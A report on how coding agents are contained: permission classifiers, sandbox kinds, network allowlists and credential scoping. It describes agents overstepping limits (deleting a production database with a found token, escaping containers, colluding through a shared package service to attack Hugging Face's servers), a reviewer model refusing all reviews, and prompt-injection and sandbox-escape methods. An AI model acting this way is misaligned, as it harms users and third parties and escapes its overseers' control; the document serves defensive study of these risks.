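For most developers, an agent that cleans up too much is a more common problem than an attack. Independent results on this problem are much worse than Anthropic's.

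In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting stale files, on simulated systems that also held coworkers' jobs and files. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. Its classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

The rest of the unsafe actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier because developers can review them through Git. In these tasks, however, some files in the folder represented live jobs and stored data, and reverting a file doesn't bring back a stopped job. As of November 2026, the exemption still applied to all project files except the protected ones. A team that keeps such files in its repository shouldn't count on auto mode to guard them.

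Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous. Their labels also came from a language model, which agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. The automated reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They blocked harmless and out-of-scope actions at similar rates, so they showed no detectable ability to tell the two apart. The researchers had Codex send commands for review even inside the sandbox, so its result includes commands that Auto-review doesn't normally review.

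A more capable reviewer didn't help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger model from the same company. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do any second-stage reviews, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. It also blocked 134 of the 224 harmless actions in the injection tasks, up from 23.

The explanation is that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. No reviewer could have known that the user meant only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

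| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A sentence stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. However, Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user will forget some limits. Even so, writing a sentence about whose files the agent may delete takes a few seconds and probably does more good than reading the next 50 approval prompts.

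Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer rates how risky an action is and how well the user authorized it. It approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

Reviewers also made errors because they couldn't see tool results. In a shared test procedure modelled on Qwen Code's reviewer, the models missed 60% of wrongful job cancellations without those results and 4% with them. That counts against Anthropic's view that its classifier "rarely needs them". But Yang and colleagues didn't show the reviewers injected text, so they measured the accuracy lost by withholding tool results but not any protection gained against injection.

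### Is a filter that sometimes fails a boundary?

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, agrees that auto mode beats asking people to approve everything, but objects that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's tester study and that a filter with a miss rate shouldn't be relied on against an attacker. Willison also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run, and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

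If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting past the reviewer, an agent that kept trying would succeed about 30% of the time before three consecutive blocks brought back manual prompts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks a command once will often, but not always, block it again. Yang and colleagues put the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

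Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but defends the classifier that approves actions in this mode as an improvement on what people actually do. Anthropic has also added hard denies, a category covering data leaks that the classifier is meant never to approve, whatever the user says. These are firmer than ordinary rules, but they work only if the classifier recognizes the leak. A user's instruction such as "don't push" is weaker, because Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic points users to deny rules for firm limits. It treats the sandbox, which the operating system enforces, as a separate layer that works alongside auto mode.

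Anthropic also has an answer to Wang and colleagues' worry that the same planted instructions might mislead both the agent and the model that judges it, because its classifier never reads the tool results. OpenAI's reviewer does read them. OpenAI argues instead that the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and treats a boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. That may reduce the pressure to approve, but it doesn't prevent deception. In some cases, OpenAI's own testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection from a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews it.

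The results on vague requests suggest that an agent and its reviewer can make the same error because both work from the same incomplete request. This can happen even if their judgement is otherwise quite different, so using a reviewer model from another company wouldn't fix the problem.

Users can follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves without going back to approving everything. For example, an ask rule for deployment commands makes Claude Code prompt the user before each matching command, while the classifier handles the rest. A developer who gets two prompts a day, both about production, is much more likely to read them than one who has to approve every action.

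## What does a sandbox enforce, and how do the kinds differ?

A sandbox limits a command's access to files and the network for as long as the command runs, even if a reviewer has misjudged the command. The kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach. A bug in that part of the kernel could let the code escape.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

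*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) distinguishes two boundaries. The boundary with the host machine protects the developer's computer from harm such as malware or deleted files. The boundary with the network stops the project's data from leaving and protects other people's machines from attacks by the agent.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that filesystem and network restrictions are each weak without the other. If commands have unlimited network access, a hijacked agent can read the private key a developer uses to log in to servers and send it to an attacker. If commands can write anywhere, the agent can change files that other programs later run outside the sandbox, and so regain network access.

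For this reason, coding tools also protect some files inside the project. Anthropic's sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's settings, the files that run when a terminal opens, and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Codex and the Zed code editor's agent make the project's whole `.git` folder read-only.

The rules on reading are much looser. By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys. Until the developer hides those files, only the network limit stops a command from leaking them.

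### System calls and the host kernel

A system call is a program's request to the kernel. Linux has several hundred kinds, and each runs its own code inside the kernel. A bug in that code can give the calling program control of the whole machine. If fewer kinds of call reach the host kernel, hostile code has less of the kernel to attack.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel in the two years to May 2026, compared with a total of 11 in the five sandbox engines they studied. Many of the kernel vulnerabilities are probably in drivers and features that a sandboxed program can't use, but the gap is large enough that it matters whether a sandbox shares the host's kernel.

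### Operating-system rules

The sandboxes built into coding agents mostly use rules that the operating system enforces. In such a sandbox, the agent's command runs as an ordinary program on the developer's machine. Its system calls go straight to the host kernel, which checks them against limits the harness set before the command started.

Sandboxes on a Mac usually use Seatbelt, which is built into the system. On Linux they often use bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command with a restricted view of the machine. Some folders might appear read-only or empty, and the network might be unavailable. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a program restrict file access for itself and everything it starts. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described a version of Codex that combined Landlock with seccomp, a kernel filter that blocks chosen system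 calls. Codex has since replaced Landlock with bubblewrap as its default on Linux and kept seccomp.

The limits also cover every program that the command starts. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Git, package managers and test runners all inherit them. The sandbox therefore restricts much of what permission checks miss, since those checks examine only the text of an install command.

Operating-system rules start quickly and need little or no setup, but hostile code can directly attack the kernel that enforces them.

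### Containers

A container also shares the host's kernel, and on Linux it relies on many of the same features as bubblewrap. It differs mainly in having its own files, including system libraries and development tools, so a developer can run the whole agent inside it. A program such as runc, which Docker uses, sets up the container, but the code inside then makes its system calls directly to the host kernel.

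Docker normally adds a seccomp filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked a recent version and found that the filter allows 361 system calls unconditionally, so a container can still use most of the kernel's interface.

On a Mac, Docker Desktop and similar products run Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so the containers share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the Mac's.

### A kernel emulated in software

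gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a substitute kernel between the agent's code and the real one. The code makes system calls as usual, but they go to the Sentry, a program that imitates Linux. The Sentry handles most of them itself and makes its own, much smaller set of calls to the host. A filter limits it to 84 different ones.

To attack the host kernel, hostile code would normally have to take over the Sentry first and then find a bug it could reach through those 84 calls. However, programs that depend on a call the Sentry doesn't support will fail or have to do without it.

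### MicroVMs

A microVM gives the agent's code its own real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles all of the code's system calls. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, provides simulated hardware such as a disk and a network card. Only the monitor makes calls to the host kernel, so an attacker inside the microVM has to compromise the monitor to get out.

The best-known monitor is Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its cloud services Lambda and Fargate. According to Prasakis, the hosted sandbox services E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs. Firecracker's own filter limits it to 55 system calls.

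Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but doesn't rank Seatbelt against a microVM. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy inside it. Prasakis thinks the comparison depends on the threat and needs its own study.

A separate kernel doesn't protect anything the developer shares with the sandbox. Anthropic warns that an agent inside a microVM can still damage the code in the project folder if it can write to that folder.

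### Five products on one machine

Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared three microVM products, gVisor and one container product on a single Linux server, all with default settings. They ran two jobs 100 times each. The light job printed a line of text, and the heavy one started Python and loaded two data-analysis libraries. For each product, they recorded how many different system calls reached the host kernel. They also checked which of 28 details of the host, such as its processor model, were visible to code inside the sandbox, and how quickly each product adopted new versions of its engine.

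| Product | Engine | Different host calls, light and heavy job | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Engine version in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor (microVM) | 5 and 8 | 1 | Unchanged for over 471 days |
| e2b, self-hosted | Firecracker (microVM) | 13 and 13 | 0 | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun (microVM) | 22 and 25 | 0 | Updated every 1–3 months |
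| gVisor | Sentry (emulated kernel) | 33 and 41 | 2 | Always current |
| Daytona | runc (container) | 57 and 62 | 10 | Current, through Docker |

The counts fit the theory well. The microVM counts hardly rise with the heavier job because the guest kernel handles the extra work, whereas the container sends everything to the host.

These are the calls that harmless programs needed, and hostile code could try others. The filters give a better idea of the worst case, and comparing them changes the order. Firecracker's filter allows 55 different calls and gVisor's allows 84. microsandbox made only 25 in the test, but it had no filter, so an attacker who took over its monitor could try any call the kernel offers.

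Daytona ran its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's usual system call filter and several other protections, so it isn't typical of hardened containers. The same Python job would probably need about 62 system calls in a well-configured container too, but hostile code there would have fewer other calls available.

The ten details that leaked from Daytona included the host's memory size and the serial numbers of its disks. Such a leak can help an attacker recognize the machine and choose an attack that suits it, though it doesn't itself let anyone out of the sandbox.

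### How long fixes take to arrive

An engine's developers can fix a bug within hours, but the fix doesn't protect a product that still ships the old engine. In this comparison, the developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc almost always released a fix on the day they announced the vulnerability. gVisor's developers shipped their four most recent fixes between 165 and 458 days before the bugs received public identifiers.

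The products varied far more. gVisor's users get each fix as soon as it is released, and Daytona's default installation gets current versions of runc through Docker. But arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for over 471 days, while Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 newer releases.

The 471-day figure is the age of the engine version, and no missing fix had been available for that long. arrakis lacked two important fixes, one available for about 90 days and the other for about a week. The self-hosted version of e2b was at least 44 days behind on a serious Firecracker fix. Nobody outside the company could tell which version e2b's hosted service used.

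These figures date from May 2026, and any of the products may have been updated since. They still show that the kind of sandbox doesn't predict how well its maker maintains it. The product with the fewest host calls had the oldest engine, while the container product, which had the weakest isolation, was up to date.

### Why there is no overall winner

Andronchik and Lokhmakov assess each product on four separate questions rather than combining their results into one ranking: how hard it is to escape, what code inside can learn about the host, whether the operator can add further protections, and whether fixes arrive promptly. No product did well on all four. An overall score would require weighing, for example, leaked serial numbers against a month without patches, and different operators would reasonably weigh them differently.

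Counting passes would also be a misleading way to compare the products. microsandbox passed three of the four questions outright, more than any other product. But its engine, libkrun, has no public fuzzing (testing with huge numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs), so its lack of published vulnerabilities may only mean that few people have looked for them. gVisor was the only product with a clear pass on escape, because it had few exposed calls, continuous public fuzzing and no escape vulnerabilities in the two years studied.

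A small number of calls doesn't guarantee a sound boundary either. Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five, yet both vulnerabilities published for it in those two years affected the boundary with the host. A filter limits which parts of the kernel an attacker can reach, but the monitor itself can have bugs.

The study assumes one operator who runs untrusted code on their own server, so its results don't apply to a service that runs many customers' code side by side. It also included none of the operating-system sandboxes that come with coding agents, the kind most developers will encounter first. There are no measurements of those sandboxes comparable to the figures for microVMs and containers.

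### Network allowlists

Blocking the network completely is simple, but the charting task needs a package from the internet. Most tools therefore support an allowlist of sites that commands may contact. They enforce it with a proxy, a program that relays network requests.

In Claude Code, the proxy runs on the developer's machine but outside the sandbox. The operating system stops sandboxed commands from connecting directly, so they must go through the proxy, which checks the name of the requested site against a list of allowed sites. Common tools such as npm work through the proxy, but most database programs try to connect directly and fail, even if their server is on the list.

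By default the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check which site a command contacts but not what the command sends. Many useful sites also accept uploads, so a command that can download code from github.com may also be able to post private data there. Anthropic warns about this case, and about hostile code that gets past a check based only on site names. A team that needs a stronger guarantee can install its own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

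A short list of allowed sites helps, but even one site can give a command a way to send data out. The npm registry, for example, accepts uploads because developers publish packages there, although publishing requires an account. Keeping secrets where the command can't read them is more reliable.

The settings can also be misleading. In Codex, turning on network access for commands gives them unrestricted access unless the user also turns on the proxy, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Claude Code's bypass mode, commands can reach sites outside the allowlist unless the user has made the list strict. Internally, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

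### What the main tools do by default

The tools' own documentation shows similar limits on writing and very different starting points:

| Tool | Sandbox on by default? | Where commands can write | What they can read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (October 2026) | No | Project and a temporary folder, except protected files | Nearly everything | Allowlist starts empty; new sites need approval |
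| Codex (June 2026) | Yes | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` | Broad access; users can hide chosen files | Off; needs approval |
| Cursor | Yes | Project and temporary folder | Most files, except those the user has listed as off limits | Blocked unless allowed |
| Zed (August 2026) | Yes | Project and a temporary folder, except `.git` | Nearly everything | Off; needs approval |

The Claude Code row describes the sandbox after the user has turned it on. Cursor is another code editor with a built-in agent. Its row combines information from Cursor's *Terminal* and the earlier announcement *Agent Sandboxing*. Cursor has since added a built-in list of allowed sites and separate lists for each project.

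By default, a new Claude Code user in a terminal gets a classifier but no sandbox, while a new Codex user gets the reverse. Codex's default is safer against a malicious package because the sandbox also limits what the package's code can do when the agent runs the tests. However, it interrupts users whenever they install something.

Even an active sandbox may not cover everything the agent does. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and any extra tool servers running on the developer's machine have the developer's full access. Zed's *Sandboxing* lists only two covered tools, one for terminal commands and one for fetching web pages. A developer can put everything behind a single boundary by running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic recommends for unattended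 work. Claude Code's cloud sessions already run in virtual machines, and Codex's run in containers.

If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, and Zed may do the same with a warning. A team that relies on Claude Code's sandbox should turn on the setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox unless the user runs it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. Cursor and Zed also depend on WSL there, while Codex has its own Windows sandbox.

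Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Normally the user or the classifier has to approve this, but an existing allow rule for the command also approves the retry. A rule that someone saved months ago to avoid a prompt can therefore let the command run unsandboxed. Users can turn these retries off.

### The charting task inside a sandbox

Suppose the developer from the earlier example turns on Claude Code's sandbox before asking for the charting library. The sandbox should allow writes to the project and connections to the npm registry, hide the home directory, and block everything else.

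Project files are writable by default. To hide the home directory, the developer can use a sample configuration from Anthropic's *Sandboxing* that blocks reads of the home directory but allows reads of the project. The project is usually inside the home directory, but it stays readable because the narrower rule takes precedence. In their personal settings, the developer then adds registry.npmjs.org to the allowlist, makes the list strict so that Claude Code refuses other sites without asking, and turns off retries outside the sandbox.

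The agent's commands would then fare roughly like this:

| What a command tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Download the charting library from the npm registry | The proxy allows it |
| Save the library in the project and update the lockfile | The operating system allows it |
| Read a private key in the home directory | The operating system refuses |
| Send the project's test data to an unfamiliar site | The proxy refuses |
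| Change the code and run the tests | The operating system allows it |
| Add a script that Git would run automatically | The operating system refuses |
| Push the branch to GitHub | The proxy refuses, so the developer pushes it |

If the library turned out to be malicious, its code could run during the tests, but the sandbox would stop it from opening the developer's keys or contacting its author's server. The sandbox would block these actions even if the developer didn't recognize the library as dangerous.

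The first attempt will probably fail because common tools need files in the home directory. npm normally keeps a cache there, Git keeps the developer's name and email there, and some developers install their programming tools there. The developer can allow those particular folders and files, or move the cache into the project. Reopening the whole home directory would also fix the errors, but it would expose the keys. On a Mac, tests that start a local web server need another setting, which also lets commands contact other services running on the machine.

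Sandboxes differ in whether an agent can commit its work from inside them. Claude Code's sandbox allows commits but protects Git's hooks and configuration. Codex and Zed protect the entire `.git` folder, so the commit has to run outside the sandbox, with approval.

Claude Code's own file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so it can still read a home directory that the sandbox hides from commands. To block this, the developer needs a permission rule or a container around the whole agent.

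The sandbox can't protect the project from code that is allowed to change it. A malicious package could alter the application or its build script, and the developer might later run either one in an ordinary terminal with full access. Zed warns about this and advises users to review the changes before committing them.

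## How well have sandboxes held up in use?

In most publicly reported failures of coding agents' sandboxes, the isolation held, but data left through a connection that the sandbox had to allow, or a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on something the agent had written. The main exception is a July 2026 security test at OpenAI, in which agents also broke out of their containers. There is very little public evidence on how many attacks sandboxes stop, and many developers don't use one.

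### Who uses a sandbox

Before building a microVM sandbox for Macs, Prasakis ran an informal online survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of the 68, 26 (38.2%) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one.

Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, such as opening a test server that runs inside the sandbox, and eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, and another nine thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

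Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal, and these percentages can't be generalised to all developers. Prasakis recruited people through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of them worked in security. Nearly 87% of the agent users used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default. Some of the 26 Codex users may have had a sandbox without realising it, because Codex turns one on by default. Even if the 68 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 50%.

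If many developers have never thought about sandboxes, turning them on by default should help more than making them stronger. Zed turned them on by default for all its users in version 1.14.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, corporate security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

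### What fewer prompts measure

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better.

Neither figure measures how many attacks were stopped. Claude Code's bypass mode also removes nearly all prompts, and it provides no protection. Cursor explicitly aimed for convenience as well as security, introducing its February 2026 post on the sandbox as an account of how it would "reduce interruptions while improving security".

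Fewer prompts can still improve security indirectly. Cursor noticed that users' allow rules were often too broad, and that even rules for seemingly harmless commands gave the agent more access than users wanted. A sandbox lets those commands run without an allow rule. However, Yan's participants blocked no more overreach when they saw fewer prompts, so a sandbox probably won't make people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

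The best argument for sandboxing as a security measure comes from a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but also told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs. Anthropic says a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, because the user had typed the instruction, and concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. This is convincing, since a command can't send anything to a server it can't reach, but it is based on reasoning about how a sandbox works rather than a count of attacks that one has stopped.

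### Models that try to escape

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can break out of containers. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI.

The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each, a model can run commands inside a container and has to read a file on the machine outside. The researchers tell the model to escape, but not which weakness they have planted. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape does no harm.

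The researchers rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to solve them. The large models reliably solved tasks on the two easiest levels, which would take a professional under half an hour. Many of these tasks involved misconfigured containers, such as ones with far more privileges than they needed. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such mistakes easily arise in developer tools and quickly built prototypes. On level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their runs. No model in the original tests solved a task on level 4 or 5. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

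The results for the harder levels are now out of date. An updated version of the paper adds results for several models released within two months of the original publication. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, did so well that the public benchmark could no longer measure its limits. The newer models could use 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per run, compared with 2.5 million in the original tests. Success rose with the token budget in those original tests, so some of the improvement may come from the larger budget rather than from better models.

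Every task includes a known weakness that the researchers put there, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can escape from a well-configured, fully patched container. The benchmark does show that leaving a known weakness in place has become much riskier. Careful people also leave weaknesses in by accident. While Marchand and colleagues were building the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out, two of which relied on default login details in the surrounding virtual machine.

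### Failures around the sandbox

When Anthropic launched Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Its 2026 account is more cautious and describes a case where isolation wasn't enough.

Claude Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network allowlist included them. Outside researchers showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude send the user's other files to an attacker's account on those same servers. The virtual machine worked as designed, and the proxy allowed the uploads because their destination was approved. Anthropic fixed the problem by accepting only requests that belong to the user's own session. It now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the site offers, not just to contact it.

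Three other reports, received between mid-2025 and January 2026, were about Claude Code processing files from a newly opened project before the user had agreed to trust it and before any protection applied. A malicious project could therefore run code as soon as the user opened it. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

Other companies' products had similar problems. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, security researchers in July 2026 reported seven flaws in Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Generally, trusted programs outside the sandbox acted on files the agent had written inside it. The vendors fixed most of the flaws, but Google judged the two in Antigravity hard to exploit and left them unpatched.

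### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym at the time, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately. The agents had no direct internet access and could install packages only through an internal service, which fetched them from public registries. The agents were also supposed to be fully isolated from one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

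None of these boundaries held. Agents used the shared package service to exchange messages, and they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in it. OpenAI's technical report also describes two agents that each escaped its container and took control of the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of those agents from reaching the internet directly, but the agent reached it through the package service.

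OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission during an earlier training run, but the people who later handled the security response didn't grasp how serious the problem was.

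METR's investigation is independent evidence of how the agents behaved. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from agents' transcripts and messages. They didn't check OpenAI's technical report or its plans for repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says no important undisclosed redactions remained. The account of how the isolation failed and what has changed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its main findings.

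OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and changed the research environment in several ways:

- OpenAI required microVM sandboxes for all work in that environment.
- It initially blocked all outgoing network connections.
- It removed the shared package service entirely.
- It began requiring automated monitoring of models' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

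OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, some research was slowly resuming, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. Its technical report concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

### Does configuration matter more than the kind of isolation?

Pillar Security, which published the July reports on coding agents, argues that the kind of isolation matters less than which threats it is designed for and which boundaries it actually enforces. NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, gives compatible advice. Its mandatory controls include limits on network access, on writing outside the project, and on changing configuration files anywhere. Developers can apply these settings in several kinds of sandbox.

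Most of the cases support this view. Claude Cowork already used a virtual machine, one of the stronger kinds of isolation, but the files still got out. A microVM also wouldn't stop a trusted program on the developer's computer from acting on a file in a shared project folder. Anthropic says the standard isolation software in its products, including gVisor and the software that runs its virtual machines, has been dependable. The failure was in a proxy Anthropic had written itself.

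InfoQ (2026) reports that an audit found three incidents, across six runs of Anthropic's own security tests, in which Claude models reached the public internet and compromised real systems. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a mistake in the network configuration had left open a route that extra kernel protection would not have closed.

However, the claim is only this strong if "configuration" includes nearly everything around the sandbox. OpenAI's package service contained an unknown flaw that no setting would have removed. Letting so many agents share one service with its own internet access was a design choice, and a more cautious design would have limited the damage. A sandbox's connections seem to have mattered more, so far, than how it separates a program from the kernel.

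The kind of isolation matters more when code attacks the kernel. Six of the 18 tasks in the container benchmark involved the host or its kernel. A microVM's separate kernel should help against such attacks, but Marchand and colleagues excluded escapes from virtual machines, so their results can't show how much safer a microVM would be.

OpenAI's switch to microVMs suggests that it no longer considered containers sufficient for these tests. It also changed the network rules and removed the package service at the same time, so the episode can't show how much each change helped. A microVM with access to the same flawed service would still have had a way to reach the internet.

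Publicly reported cases would also include more misconfigurations than microVM escapes even if both were equally dangerous, because a researcher can often find a misconfiguration in an afternoon, while an escape may take months of specialist work. Even so, it is fairly clear that most developers should restrict the network and shared files first, then consider stronger isolation if the agent will run code that might attack the kernel.

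### Ordinary coding and security tests

The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent will attack its sandbox. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software and had turned off many of the safeguards that its public products use. It had also given them tasks that may have had no solution, whereas an agent asked for a charting library can finish the job. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group.

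OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The figure comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident, but a large difference is plausible.

Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. It doesn't report how often this happens, so it's unclear whether a typical developer would ever encounter it.

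The security tests are better evidence of what happens once a capable model starts to attack, whether because of a prompt injection or because it keeps trying to finish an impossible task. The container benchmark and the Hugging Face incident suggest that strong models can find and exploit weaknesses that an ordinary program never would. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

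Internal package services like the one in OpenAI's setup are also common outside AI laboratories. Many companies have developers install packages through one, and a coding agent may use the same service. A company with this arrangement should patch and restrict the service as carefully as the sandbox, because an agent without direct internet access may be able to reach the internet through it.

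## What limits the damage when an agent holds credentials?

The damage depends mainly on what the credential allows. Even an agent in a well-built sandbox may need to connect to GitHub or a cloud provider, where it can do anything its credential permits. A credential broker prevents theft of the key but leaves the agent's access unchanged. Restricting the credential itself reduces that access, although no public study has measured how much harm this prevents in coding work.

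In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database hosted by Railway, a cloud company. According to Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and decided that deleting a storage volume was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The token covered the customer's whole account, so a single request was enough to delete the volume. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but deletions made directly through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour window to the API, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms.

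A sandbox that hid the token would probably have prevented this. But an agent that deploys software to Railway needs a token and a connection to Railway's API, and a sandbox that allows the connection normally allows deletion requests too.

Excessive read access can also do harm. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious post in a project's public bug tracker led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. A single token covered every repository the user could reach.

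### Three limits on a credential

For the charting task, a scoped credential can tightly limit resources, actions and time. The agent needs access to only one repository, for perhaps an hour. It has to read the code, push a branch and open a pull request, but it doesn't need to delete branches or change the repository's settings.

Railway's tokens show the difference between limiting resources and limiting actions. A token can cover an account, a shared workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to one environment, such as the copy used for testing. A token for the test environment couldn't have deleted the production database. But these limits apply only to resources, so a token for the production environment could presumably still have deleted it. The customer's token had the broadest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice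 obvious.

GitHub's classic personal access tokens work on every repository their owner can access and are "allowed to live forever" (GitHub, 2022). In 2022 GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens, which let developers choose the repositories and permissions. GitHub recommends setting an expiry date on classic tokens and removes any that go unused for a year, but that doesn't stop a thief who is using one. Some developers still need classic tokens, because fine-grained ones don't work with a few parts of GitHub's API or with an organization's repositories when the developer is an outside collaborator.

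A narrow token does little good if the agent can also reach a broader one. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a benchmark, ToolPrivBench, in which models often chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough, especially after a temporary failure. The Railway agent similarly used a token it found. A developer who creates a narrow token for an agent should also keep their own login out of its reach.

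Limits on an agent's access can also be too tight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites one organization's account of a year of agent deployments, in which agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information. This evidence is only anecdotal, and it supports expanding read access more than write access.

### Four arrangements for the charting task

Suppose the agent goes wrong while adding the charting library, either through its own mistake or because of a prompt injection. The possible damage depends on how the developer gave it access to GitHub:

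| Arrangement | What the agent could change | What someone could steal | How long the access would work |
|---|---|---|---|
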